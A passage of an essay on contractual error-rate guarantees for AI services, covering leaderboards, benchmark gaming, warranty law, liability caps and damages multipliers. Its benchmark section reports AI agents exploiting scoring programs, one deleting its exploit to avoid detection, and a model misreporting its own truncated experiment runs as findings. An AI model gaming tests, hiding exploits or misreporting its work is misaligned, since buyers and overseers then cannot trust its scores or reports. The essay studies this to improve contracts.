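Singh and colleagues analysed two million Arena votes on 243 models from 42 providers and found that the site let a few providers do this. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. To see how much luck alone could change a score, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They disclose this, and the result for the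 identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the site.

The effect could be large in a contract. Under the invoice clause, a model with an error rate of 2% has about a 5% chance of passing. If the provider could test 27 equally bad versions, each on a new sample, and report only the best result, the chance that at least one passed would be about 75% (1 − 0.95²⁷).

A fairly easy remedy is for the parties to name the version before anyone draws the sample, and to count every official test. Singh and colleagues similarly asked the Arena's organisers to publish every score and to cap each provider at, say, three private versions at a time. The provider can still run as many tests as it likes on its own questions, which is ordinary quality control. But it can no longer discard an unlucky result, so it may want a slightly more generous limit in return.

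The contract should also require the provider to test the same version it sells. The Arena gave no guarantee that the model on its public leaderboard matched the one customers could use.

### Exploiting the scoring program

An agent benchmark gives a model a job to do on a computer, such as repairing a program or booking something on a website, and another program usually checks the result. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches agent benchmarks for ways to get a high score without doing the job. On ten popular benchmarks, the tool found 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine without solving a single task. Often the model worked in the same environment as the scoring program, or the scoring program relied on results that the model could alter.

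The researchers built the tool to find exploits, so the audit shows how vulnerable the benchmarks are but doesn't measure how much of any published score came from cheating. Wang and colleagues cite three real cases, however. A coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' own records. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, saw o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploit the scoring in more than 30% of test runs without being told to. A 2026 Anthropic report described a model that deleted its exploit afterwards to avoid detection. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test or when somebody frames the task differently.

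Repairing the benchmarks worked only when their basic design was sound. One round of repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but the tool then found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Those four already kept the model well separated from the scoring. Further rounds cut the share to below 10% on all four, and to zero on two of them.

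This complicates the case for guaranteeing code. Code seemed the easiest output to cover because a program can grade it for almost nothing, but a program is also easier to fool than a clerk reading an invoice. The buyer therefore has to pay someone to secure the grading program and check a sample of the passing answers by hand. That is still likely to cost much less than having a lawyer grade legal advice.

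### Deliberate gaming and honest overfitting

A model is overfitted to a test when it does better on that test than on new questions of the same kind. This can happen unintentionally. The SWE-bench problems came from public code that many developers use for training, and OpenAI found signs of contamination in its own models as well as its competitors'. Publishing only the best of 27 results, however, is deliberate. Exploits that a model finds are somewhere in between, because the developer may have done nothing to encourage them and may not know about them.

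A contract might reasonably call for a new test after honest overfitting, but let the buyer leave at once and recover its fees after deliberate manipulation. However, the evidence of intent is in the provider's training records and internal messages, which the buyer can't see. Even a clear case of contamination looks the same from outside whether an engineer added the test questions on purpose or a web crawler picked them up.

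It therefore seems better if the main remedy doesn't depend on intent. If the model fails on new questions, the provider owes the agreed sum whatever the reason. The contract can reserve harsher consequences for a short list of acts that leave a record, such as submitting for testing a version that customers can't buy. Honest providers also have reason to prefer this. No developer can be certain that a published question is absent from its training data, so even a careful developer who promised this could breach the contract by accident.

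Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the best reward is smaller when a seller can spend resources on distorting the measure, even if the measure has no random error, because part of any increase in the reward pays for more distortion.

### What benchmarks still predict

Benchmark scores are still useful, mainly because the differences between models are often bigger than the distortions. *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of optimisation problems drawn from published research, tested whether models could describe a paper's problem and method from its title alone. The researchers then removed every task whose paper any model seemed to recognise, leaving 74 of 180. Some middle-ranked models swapped places, but the leaders stayed the same. The researchers acknowledge that a model can fail to describe a paper and still have seen it.

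Some scores also match human judgements of real work. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The same two models tied for first when Epoch tried them on its own staff's work, each meeting 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, October 2026). In a separate measure, people compare AI work on freelance projects with a professional's. The share of projects on which the best AI did at least as well as the professional rose from 2.5% at the measure's launch to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). So the progress that benchmarks record is real, although performance on paid work was far lower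 than many benchmark scores would suggest.

But a high rank on the index does not mean that a model can do the work unaided. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on tests of those two models and four others on Epoch's tasks. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the employee standard.

That result does not prove that anyone gamed a benchmark, because the tasks came from one employer, and another employer's work might have suited the models better. Models also have different strengths. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own set of professional tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, but called it bad at software engineering. An index can hide such differences by averaging them. In October, for instance, GPT-6 Astra led overall and in mathematics, but Claude Fable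 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164.

Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores differ from performance on real work. Developers sometimes train for the benchmark. Benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and their designers often aim to separate new models from old ones rather than compare models with people. One of the October failures would be hard to catch automatically. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models with a length limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models.

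A rough ranking may be enough for a buyer choosing between suppliers, but the price of a guarantee depends on how often the model will get that buyer's questions wrong. A benchmark can correctly show that one model is better than another without showing whether the better one's error rate on those questions is 1% or 5%.

### Drafting against gaming

A contract can require the model to answer a minimum share of questions. With a minimum of 95%, the model in the earlier example could decline only 50 of the 1,000. If it declined 50 hard questions but could not tell which ones it would get wrong, it would make about 34.5 errors in 950 answers. That is an error rate of 3.6%, so the provider could no longer reach 1% by having the model decline questions. But the model would have to answer the other 250 hard questions, including some that a cautious buyer would rather it left blank. The grader also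 needs a rule for hedged replies.

Using several measures makes it harder for a provider to profit from neglecting one of them. A buyer of research might measure false claims, missing sources and serious omissions separately. But each measure needs its own grading, and each extra test gives an honest provider another chance to fail, as does each extra month of testing. Averaging the results into one score reduces that risk but lets a strong result hide a weak one. The provider can still neglect anything the measures don't cover.

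Fresh questions are the best protection against contamination and tuning. The invoice clause supplies them automatically, because a provider can't have trained its model on an invoice that the customer hadn't yet received. Much of the evidence about public benchmarks is therefore less worrying for a guarantee that samples the buyer's own recent work than for a contract that promises a published score or reuses a fixed set of questions.

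Some of the buyer's questions will still resemble old ones. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions people asked on the Arena in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January. This repetition gives providers with access to the old questions an advantage in a public ranking. It matters less in a guarantee, because a model that has learned the answers to questions a buyer repeats really is more accurate for that buyer.

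Grading each new sample is expensive, as is writing questions when the buyer doesn't have enough work of its own to sample. Kan and colleagues worked with 14 specialist data suppliers to produce 206 tasks in 11 fields, or about 19 per field. Showing that a model errs less than 1% of the time takes at least 299 answers. OpenAI calls tests that experts write and grade privately "resource-intensive", though it considers them increasingly necessary. Unused questions also have to stay secret, so an independent verifier should keep them.

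Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests another approach, separating the work. They found that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the others to another worker, with weak ones. A buyer could similarly put invoice extraction under a strict guarantee and buy market research at a flat price, with no payment tied to a score. The buyer would then have no guarantee on the research, however, where it is least able to judge the answers. Separate contracts also don't fully separate the work if both use the same model, because changes that improve the invoice results may also affect the research answers. Using two providers would avoid that, but the buyer would have to manage both.

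## Whether a court would enforce an error-rate promise

A court would probably treat a negotiated limit on errors as binding, even if the same contract contained a general disclaimer. The buyer would find it harder to prove its losses from the breach and to recover more than the liability cap allows.

Suppose a property fund pays an AI provider $120,000 a year to summarise 5,000 leases, or $24 each. The parties negotiate one sentence: "The model will make no more than 2% material errors." They attach the provider's standard terms, which disclaim any warranty of accuracy, exclude indirect losses and cap liability at a year's fees. The fund's lawyers later check 500 randomly chosen summaries and find material errors in 25, or 5%. One summary left out a tenant's right to leave early, and the fund says this led it to overpay for the building by $900,000.

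### A promise or sales talk

A US court would probably start from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law whose rules on the sale of goods nearly every state has adopted. Under section 2-313 (*Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample*, New York State Senate), a seller's promise or statement of fact about the goods is an express warranty if it becomes part of the basis of the bargain, even if the seller never uses the word "guarantee". The next subsection (*N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-313*, Public.Law) excludes a seller's mere opinion or praise. A court would therefore probably treat "highly reliable" as sales talk, or puffery, whereas an error rate of "no more than 2%" is a testable claim.

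Investors' lawsuits suggest how much wording can matter. Cooley's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026) describes a ruling in which a company's technical statements about its AI survived an early challenge, but plain-English versions of them did not. In another case, qualifiers such as "we believe" helped the software company GitLab. These rulings concern what companies told shareholders, so they are only a rough guide to warranties. Still, a provider that writes "we believe errors will stay below 2%" has probably given an opinion rather than a warranty.

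The fund's sentence leaves out what the 2% is a percentage of and what makes an error material. Those omissions probably wouldn't make it void. Under section 2-204, a sales contract with open terms is valid if the parties meant to make a contract and the court has a reasonably certain basis for a remedy. The greater risk is that a judge will choose a meaning that neither side wanted.

The England and Wales Court of Appeal, in *St Albans City and District Council v ICL* (1996), found a definite promise in much looser language. In 1988 ICL agreed to supply the council with software for a new local tax. Parliament had not finished the legislation, so the council asked bidders for "a firm commitment" to a system that would meet whatever the law required. ICL's software overstated the relevant population by 2,966, or about 3%, so the council set the tax too low. The court held that ICL had promised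 software that would let the council report that population accurately.

ICL argued that the council knew the software was still in development and had therefore accepted it "bugs and all" unless ICL was negligent. The judges rejected this argument. An AI provider might similarly argue that everybody knows models make mistakes. The fund could reply that it had accepted mistakes in at most 2% of cases. But a population count has one right answer, which made the breach in St Albans much easier to identify than a material error in a lease summary would be.

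### The disclaimer in the standard terms

The official comment on section 2-313, in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, explains that express warranties rest on the "dickered" parts of a deal, meaning the terms the parties bargained over. It calls a standard-form disclaimer "repugnant" to those terms. Under section 2-316(1), a court must read the warranty and the disclaimer as consistent if it reasonably can, and otherwise the disclaimer has no effect. A promise of no more than 2% material errors is hard to reconcile with a refusal to promise any accuracy at all, so the fund's sentence should prevail.

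The provider might have a better argument if the contract said that its standard terms override anything else the parties signed. The fund could avoid that dispute by adding that the 2% limit applies despite any disclaimer. In St Albans, the court held ICL liable even though ICL had written in its bid that it could not give performance guarantees and accepted no liability for the statements in the document.

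In *When the Tool Breaks*, Austin Litle, Morris and Das (2026) would apply the American rule to marketing as well. They discuss a lawyer who lost his fee after CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters's legal research tool, invented quotations in an appeal. Thomson Reuters had advertised the tool as reliable but was not a party to the proceedings. Austin Litle and colleagues argue that such advertising creates an express warranty that terms of service cannot disclaim.

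That argument is weak because "reliable" may be puffery and because section 2-316(1) is subject to a rule that limits the use of statements made outside a final written contract. Many software contracts state that they contain the whole agreement, which makes it hard to rely on an earlier advertisement. A buyer who cares about an accuracy figure on a provider's website should therefore have it copied into the contract.

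It is also doubtful whether these sections cover an online model, because they belong to Article 2 of the Code, which governs goods. In a leading case about software on diskettes, the court applied Article 2 partly because both sides agreed that it should. A customer of an online model receives no diskette, and US courts have disagreed about whether Article 2 covers software used online. In St Albans, Sir Iain Glidewell, one of the three judges, thought that a disk carrying a program was goods but that the program alone was not.

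This matters less for the fund than it might seem, because courts also enforce express promises in contracts for services. They generally give a specific, negotiated term priority over a general one. Article 2 is more useful to a buyer with no express promise because it implies basic warranties of quality, but providers' standard terms exclude those warranties.

### Proving the breach

The fund has to prove the breach. Under Article 2, a buyer who has accepted goods must prove that they fall short of the warranty, and a buyer suing in England also has to prove its case. Under Article 2, the buyer also loses any remedy if it doesn't notify the seller within a reasonable time after it discovered the problem or should have discovered it. A fund that checked nothing for two years might therefore be too late, although it could reply that the errors were hard to notice.

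Courts in both countries generally ask whether a breach is more likely than not, which is a lower standard than the 95% confidence statisticians often require. The fund's 25 errors in 500 would meet both standards, because a model with a true error rate of 2% would make 25 or more errors less than once in 10,000 tries. Twelve errors would be a closer case. A model with a true rate of exactly 2% would make 12 or more about 30% of the time, so a statistician would call the evidence inconclusive. But if the judge started by treating every error rate as equally likely, 12 errors would make it about 79% likely that the true rate was above 2%.

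The provider would no doubt dispute that starting point and produce its own test results. The parties can avoid the argument by defining breach as a set number of errors in a sample, as the invoice clause does, so that the court only has to count them.

A court would still have to decide which errors were material. If the provider's experts persuaded the judge that 12 of the 25 were trivial, the measured rate would fall to 2.6%, and the fund's strong case would become weak. The fund would probably need a lawyer to explain each disputed lease, and the provider could hire its own lawyer to contest those explanations. The parties could instead name an expert in the contract and agree to accept that person's decision on each summary, which would be cheaper than a trial.

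### Linking the breach to a loss

Even a provider that kept its promise could have made the mistake that cost the fund $900,000. The parties agreed that up to 2% of the summaries could contain material errors, so a single error is not a breach. The fund has to show that this error would not have occurred if the provider had met the limit.

Let *r* be the actual error rate and *p* the promised maximum. If a compliant model would have made some of the same errors and no others, the share of errors due to the breach is

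(*r* − *p*) ÷ *r*.

With *r* at 5% and *p* at 2%, the share is 60%, so any given error is more likely than not to be due to the breach. If the actual rate were 3%, the share would be only a third, and the fund would fail to prove causation even though the provider had broken its promise. On this reasoning, the buyer can recover for a single error only if the actual rate is more than twice the promised one. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a US appeals court similarly asked for evidence that a morning-sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

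No court seems to have applied this reasoning to an AI model, and a judge might prefer evidence about the particular mistake. For instance, the fund would have much stronger evidence than a ratio if it could show that the provider had switched to a cheaper model and that the original model summarised the same lease correctly.

The provider would also blame the fund for relying on a $24 summary to buy a building, when the fund knew that some summaries would be wrong and a lawyer could have read that one lease. In St Albans, ICL blamed the council for not running the count again. The judges found that nothing had alerted the council to the error in time, and that it could rely on ICL's assurance that an update would fix a later discrepancy. The fund is in a weaker position than the council because it had agreed to a 2% error rate, which is itself a warning. Its best answer would be that, before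 signing, it told the provider it would use the summaries to price buildings.

The fund could instead claim for the whole batch. Under section 2-714, the usual measure of damages is the difference between what the goods were worth and what they would have been worth as promised. At 5%, the model made about 250 errors in 5,000 summaries, or 150 more than the contract allowed. If a faulty summary is worthless, the damages for those 150 would be $3,600. The fund would argue that the loss is far greater because nobody knows which summaries are faulty, and having a lawyer check all of them at $50 each would cost $250,000. The provider would answer that the fund should have been checking anyway. Fixing a sum in the contract would settle this dispute, provided the sum complied with the rule against penalty clauses.

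### Whether the cap applies

The Supreme Court of Washington enforced a liability cap against a software buyer in *MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (2000). Mortenson, a national construction contractor, used Timberline's software in December 1993 to prepare a bid for a job at a Seattle medical centre. The program displayed "Abort: Cannot find alternate" 19 times in one day. Mortenson submitted the bid anyway, won the job, and then found that the bid was about $1.95 million too low.

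An internal Timberline memo from May 1993, two months before Mortenson ordered the software, described a bug that appeared under four conditions and concluded that it was not a major problem. Timberline had sent a newer version of the software to some of the other customers who had encountered the bug. But its licence limited damages to the licence fee. The licence text was on each diskette pouch and inside the manuals, though Mortenson said it had never seen it.

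The court held that Mortenson had accepted the terms by using the program. Under section 2-719(3), parties can exclude consequential losses (the knock-on losses from a breach) unless the exclusion is unconscionable (roughly, shockingly unfair). The majority judged the clause's fairness as of the day of the contract, so a defect discovered later could not make it unfair. They considered certainty about who bears a risk especially important for an innovative product. Justice Sanders dissented. He thought the parties had already made their contract when Timberline's dealer signed the purchase order, and that Mortenson might never have agreed to the licence.

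The property fund couldn't use that argument because it signed the provider's terms. It might rely on section 2-719(2), which gives a buyer other remedies when the only remedy in the contract fails of its essential purpose. If the provider's only duty were to rerun a faulty summary, and the second attempt were no better, a court might allow damages. Many courts would still enforce a separate exclusion of consequential losses, which would probably cover the $900,000.

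English law gives the buyer a better chance. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that contracts on its own written standard terms can limit its liability for breach only if it proves that the limit is reasonable. In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd* (ICL), ICL's terms capped its liability at £100,000. The trial judge found the cap unreasonable and awarded the council £1,314,846. According to a case summary, the reasons were ICL's size, its access to insurance for far more than the cap, and the council's weaker bargaining position.

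The Court of Appeal agreed about the cap but cut the award by £484,000 and some of the interest, because the council had recovered that money from local taxpayers the following year. The council kept £685,000 plus interest, almost seven times the cap. The judges also rejected ICL's argument that its terms were no longer standard, because negotiation had left them effectively unchanged. The fund would be in a similar position, because it negotiated a sentence on errors but left the standard cap unchanged.

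Five years later, the same court upheld a software supplier's liability limit in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson*. The buyer claimed £5.5 million under a contract worth just over £100,000, according to Osborne Clarke's *Relief at liability can be limited verdict*. The trial judge had found the limit unreasonable, but the appeal judges gave weight to the experience of the people who had made the deal. Watford's own sales terms also contained a similar exclusion. SCL's *The Rebirth of Limited Liability Clauses?* describes the decision as a move away from St Albans.

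A property fund with its own lawyers looks more like Watford than St Albans, so the cap would probably be enforceable in England as well as in Washington. The fund could then recover at most $120,000 of its $900,000 loss, and perhaps much less if the exclusion of indirect losses also applied. The Act's reasonableness test doesn't apply if English law governs the contract only because the parties chose it, so two foreign companies that pick English law don't get this protection.

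A cap is much less likely to protect a provider that lied. If the provider's own tests showed 6% errors when it promised 2%, the fund could claim fraud, and courts in both countries generally won't let a seller limit its liability for its own fraud. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) reports that a Delaware judge refused to excuse as puffery the false claims about a working AI product that a company had used to attract investment. But the fund would need evidence of what the provider knew, and most of that would be in the provider's files.

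### No published ruling so far

No published court ruling or arbitration award from 2025 or 2026 appears to decide whether a provider broke a contractual promise about an AI model's accuracy. In October 2026, Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* reviewed four hallucination cases from China, Germany and the US. The recurring questions were whether the provider was responsible for the output, whether it had taken reasonable precautions and whether the error caused legally recognised harm. Austin Litle and colleagues, who want courts to hold legal AI vendors liable, predict a verdict within five years.

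A business owner who paid for ChatGPT has sued OpenAI over confidentiality agreements that she says were faulty and left her intellectual property exposed (the Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*). She makes a contract claim and also alleges misrepresentation and breaches of consumer law, but the case doesn't concern a negotiated error rate.

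Rulings are lacking partly because few buyers have an error-rate promise to sue on. Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026) notes that in most generative AI agreements, vendors disclaim all liability for the accuracy of outputs. A buyer who does have such a promise may not notice the breach, or may find that the contract's liability cap makes a lawsuit pointless.

Arbitration may hide some disputes too. Many commercial contracts require disputes to go to an arbitrator, who holds hearings in private and sends the award only to the parties. English law generally implies a duty to keep the proceedings confidential, and American companies often write one into the contract. The public may learn of a case only if one side asks a court to enforce or overturn the award, and the winner has no need to seek enforcement if the loser pays promptly. Settlements are usually private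 as well.

Private arbitration lets the fund avoid publishing its tenants' leases and lets both sides choose an arbitrator who understands sampling. But each new buyer has to argue about the meaning of "material error" from the beginning, because there are no public decisions to guide the arbitrator. A provider that has been through ten such disputes also knows more than its next customer about how arbitrators tend to decide them.

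### Regulators and published accuracy figures

Regulators have acted against two companies over published accuracy figures. The first, Pieces Technologies, sold software that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for staff in at least four major Texas hospitals. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. Texas settled with the company in September 2024, and the Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (2024) describes its figures as "likely inaccurate".

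Pieces denied wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The settlement therefore doesn't establish the true rate, and proving a rate as low as the one Pieces stated would require checking about 300,000 summaries.

Pieces agreed to publish the definition and calculation method of any accuracy measure it advertises, or have an independent auditor substantiate its claims, according to Goodwin's *Texas AG Reaches First-of-Its-Kind Settlement With Healthcare AI Company* (2024). It must also tell customers the product's known limitations. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but Pieces paid none (Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024)). Its duties last five years, although Pieces says the state can end them after one.

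In the second case, Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed it was more than 98% accurate. In *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the underlying model's developers had trained or tuned it to classify only academic writing. Workado's customers mostly wanted to check text such as marketing copy. The model correctly identified nonacademic AI-generated text about 53% of the time. A buyer who relied on the advertised figure would have wrongly applied an error rate from one kind of task to another.

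The order bars Workado from making claims about such products without competent and reliable evidence. It also requires the company to keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement. The Federal Trade Commission gave the order final approval in a 3-0 vote. Most of its provisions can last 20 years, but the order does not require refunds.

A regulator has an easier task than the property fund in one respect. The fund must prove that the provider exceeded the promised error rate and that this caused a loss. The Commission can act if a company lacked adequate evidence for its figure when it published it, even if nobody can show the true figure or that a customer lost money. This requirement gives sellers a good reason to test before they advertise, but it doesn't compensate buyers, and a cautious seller can avoid it by publishing no figure.

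### Claims outside the contract

The fund doesn't have to show that the provider was careless or otherwise at fault, as someone suing without relying on a contractual promise often would. If the provider promised an error rate of at most 2% and the actual rate was 5%, it broke the contract no matter how carefully it built the model.

Several well-known hallucination cases are of the first kind, so they offer little evidence about guarantees. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon realised this was wrong. Walters, who had no contract claim over the answer, sued for defamation and lost in a Georgia court in May 2025. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes the judge's view that holding OpenAI liable for any mistaken output, however careful the company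 had been, would be strict liability, not negligence. The court also gave weight to OpenAI's warnings about errors. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, suggests that such warnings may carry less weight as people come to trust AI more.

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China rejected a user's claim for 9,999 yuan against a chatbot's provider. The chatbot had given him false information about a university campus, insisted that it was right, and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The court held that the chatbot could not make a binding promise on its own and that the provider had not used it to make one, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). The court also found that the provider had taken reasonable care, and that strict product liability did not apply because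 generative AI is a service without "standardized, stable, and inspectable quality metrics".

A negotiated error rate would supply what was missing in that case, which was a promise from the company itself and a metric in the contract that somebody could inspect. So although the provider won, the ruling does not prevent a court from enforcing such a guarantee.

People who have no contract with a chatbot's operator sometimes win claims over its false statements. A Hamburg court held the operator of the chatbot Grok liable after Grok falsely claimed in public that a German association received government funding (OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026)).

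A company that lets a model answer its customers can also be liable to them for its errors. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission" (quoted in PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, 2026). A company in that position would want to recover the money from the model's supplier, and would then face the same questions about disclaimers and caps as the property fund.

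### What legislation adds

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to state in the instructions for use how accurate the systems are and which metrics were used. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and scoring people's credit. The declaration would give buyers a figure to copy into a contract. Regulators can fine a provider that breaks the rule up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. But the Act sets no maximum error rate and doesn't entitle the buyer to payment if the figure is wrong. The requirement also wouldn't cover a general-purpose model that a fund uses to summarise commercial leases.

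The duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A buyer who wants to rely on Article 15 should check which date applies to its use.

Public bodies in the EU can also use voluntary model contractual clauses for buying AI, which a Commission-supported group updated in March 2025. One version is for high-risk systems and a lighter one is for the rest. The clauses require an appropriate level of accuracy but leave the parties to set the levels and metrics, and they don't cover liability or payment. A public buyer would still have to negotiate nearly everything that the property fund left out of its sentence.

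The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. A contract cannot exclude this liability. If these rules applied to the fund, they would remove most of its difficulties.

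Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. It excludes property used only for work, data used for professional purposes, and purely financial losses. A patient injured by a faulty AI system might therefore have a claim, but a company that overpays for a building because of one would have to rely on its contract.

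According to the National Law Review, a US Senate bill called the AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI developers, including for breach of express warranty. Such a law could reduce the doubt about whether an online model counts as goods. But the express-warranty provision would not help buyers who have no such warranty, and most buyers sign standard contracts that deny them one.

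## How large the payment must be when most errors go unnoticed

A provider that pays just for the errors its customer can prove will usually cover only a small part of the harm. The standard solution in economics is to raise the payment for each proven error until it also covers the errors nobody found. Contract law makes this hard to do, so the customer will often do better with a payment based on the error rate in a random sample.

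Suppose a company pays an AI provider $600,000 a year for a million answers, and each wrong answer costs the company $1,000. The chance that the company notices a given error and can prove it (the detection probability) is 5%. The model gets 2% of answers wrong, and the provider could cut that to 1% by spending $3 million a year.

### The multiplier

The improvement is well worth $3 million because it would prevent 10,000 errors and $10 million of harm. But the company would have proved only 500 of those errors. If the provider owes $1,000 for each proven error, its annual bill would fall from $1 million to $500,000 with the improvement, so the provider won't spend $3 million on it.

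If an error causes harm *h* and the buyer can prove it with probability *p*, the provider should pay

*h* ÷ *p*

for each proven error. Its average payment per error, counting the ones nobody finds, is then *p* × *h*/*p* = *h*, the full harm. In the example that means $1,000 ÷ 0.05 = $20,000 per proven error. The improvement now cuts the bill from $20 million to $10 million, so the provider makes it.

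Polinsky and Shavell's *Public Enforcement of Law* (1998) traces this formula to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. Economists largely neglected the subject until Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) revived it. Polinsky and Shavell's *Punitive Damages* (1998) applies the idea to civil courts, arguing that damages should ordinarily exceed the harm if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

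No provider would accept these terms for $600,000 a year. To be as well off as without the guarantee, it would need a fee of about $13.6 million, which covers the original $600,000, the $3 million improvement and $10 million of expected payments. The company would get the $10 million back on average. Its total cost, counting harm and net fees, would fall from $20.6 million to $13.6 million. Both sides could gain from the deal, but the company would have to pay more than 20 times the old fee and then prove hundreds of errors to recover most of it.

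### What a liability cap does to the incentive

Now suppose the contract caps the provider's liability at a year's fees, $600,000. With ordinary damages of $1,000 per proven error, the provider owes $600,000 at a 2% error rate and $500,000 at 1%. The cap cuts the reward for the improvement from $500,000 to $100,000. It also removes any damages-based reason to keep the error rate from rising above 2%, because the provider would owe $600,000 whether the rate was 2% or 20%.

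Adding the multiplier under the same cap makes things worse. At $20,000 each, 30 proven errors reach the $600,000 cap, and the company would prove that many at an error rate of just 0.06%. Cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% would then save the provider nothing. A buyer who negotiates a large payment per error but leaves the standard cap in place may therefore weaken the provider's incentive to reduce errors. For the multiplier to work in this example, the cap would have to be more than $13 million, so that the provider saves over $3 million by cutting its bill to $10 million.

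### When errors become harder to notice

The formula assumes that the detection probability stays the same when the provider improves the model. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, showed that the right payment can be very different if it doesn't. In one example, a firm can reduce the damage from a possible toxic leak from $6 million to $5 million. If doing so also lowers its chance of having to pay from 25% to 10%, ordinary damages with no multiplier give it exactly the right incentive, because the lower chance of paying also rewards taking care. The incentive depends much more on how far the firm's expected bill falls when it improves than on the size of the bill.

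Something similar could easily happen with an AI model. Suppose the provider removes the obvious mistakes first, so that the company can prove only 2% of the errors that remain. At $20,000 per proven error, the bill falls from $20 million to $4 million, so the provider would be willing to spend up to $16 million to avoid $10 million of harm. A payment of $12,500 per proven error would give the right incentive. The parties could instead recalculate the multiplier after the improvement, which would raise the payment to $50,000 and the bill to $10 million. Either way, they need to know how the share of errors the company can prove changes as the model improves, and they can't learn that by counting complaints.

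The provider can also lower the detection probability, for example by making wrong answers sound more plausible. If the company could then prove only 2.5% of them instead of 5%, the provider's bill at a 2% error rate would fall by $10 million, as much as if it had halved the number of errors.

### The penalty rule

Liquidated damages are a sum, agreed in advance, that one party owes if it breaches the contract. American courts limit such sums, usually under the rule in section 356 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US contract law. As quoted by the Court of Appeals of Washington (1989), the rule requires an amount that is "reasonable in the light of the anticipated or actual loss" and the difficulty of proving that loss. An unreasonably large sum is an unenforceable penalty. New York courts refuse to enforce a sum that is "plainly or grossly disproportionate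 to the probable loss", according to a passage quoted in Alexi's *Are liquidated damages clauses enforceable in New York*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Liquidated Damages Provisions* describes a similar test for contracts with the federal government, under which the sum must be a fair and reasonable attempt to fix just compensation.

A payment of $20,000 for a mistake that cost $1,000 looks a lot like a penalty. The company's best answer is that each proven error stands for about 20 real ones, so a year's payments would roughly match the year's harm. The rule does take account of the difficulty of proof, which is the reason for the multiplier. This argument would be stronger if the contract defined the breach as a year's excess errors, because a court that treats each wrong answer as a separate breach will compare $20,000 with $1,000. The company would also need an expert to grade a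 sample to justify the 5%, because unnoticed errors can't be counted directly.

English courts are somewhat more likely to enforce the multiplier. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a sum is a penalty only if it is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. That interest can go beyond compensation. In a case decided in the same judgment, the court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park, even though the overstay had cost the operator nothing. A company might similarly argue that it has a legitimate interest in deterring errors it can't see. The court also presumed that parties with lawyers and similar bargaining power are the best judges of what is reasonable.

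Economists disagree about whether courts should restrict these clauses. *A theory of efficient penalty* sets out the main positions. Some argue that courts should enforce whatever rational parties agree to. Others object that a penalty can stop a party from breaking a promise that costs more to keep than it is worth to the other side. This objection is weak against a correctly calculated multiplier, because the provider pays on average only for the harm it causes. If preventing an error costs more than $1,000, the provider will still prefer to make the error and pay.

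### Bonuses and price adjustments

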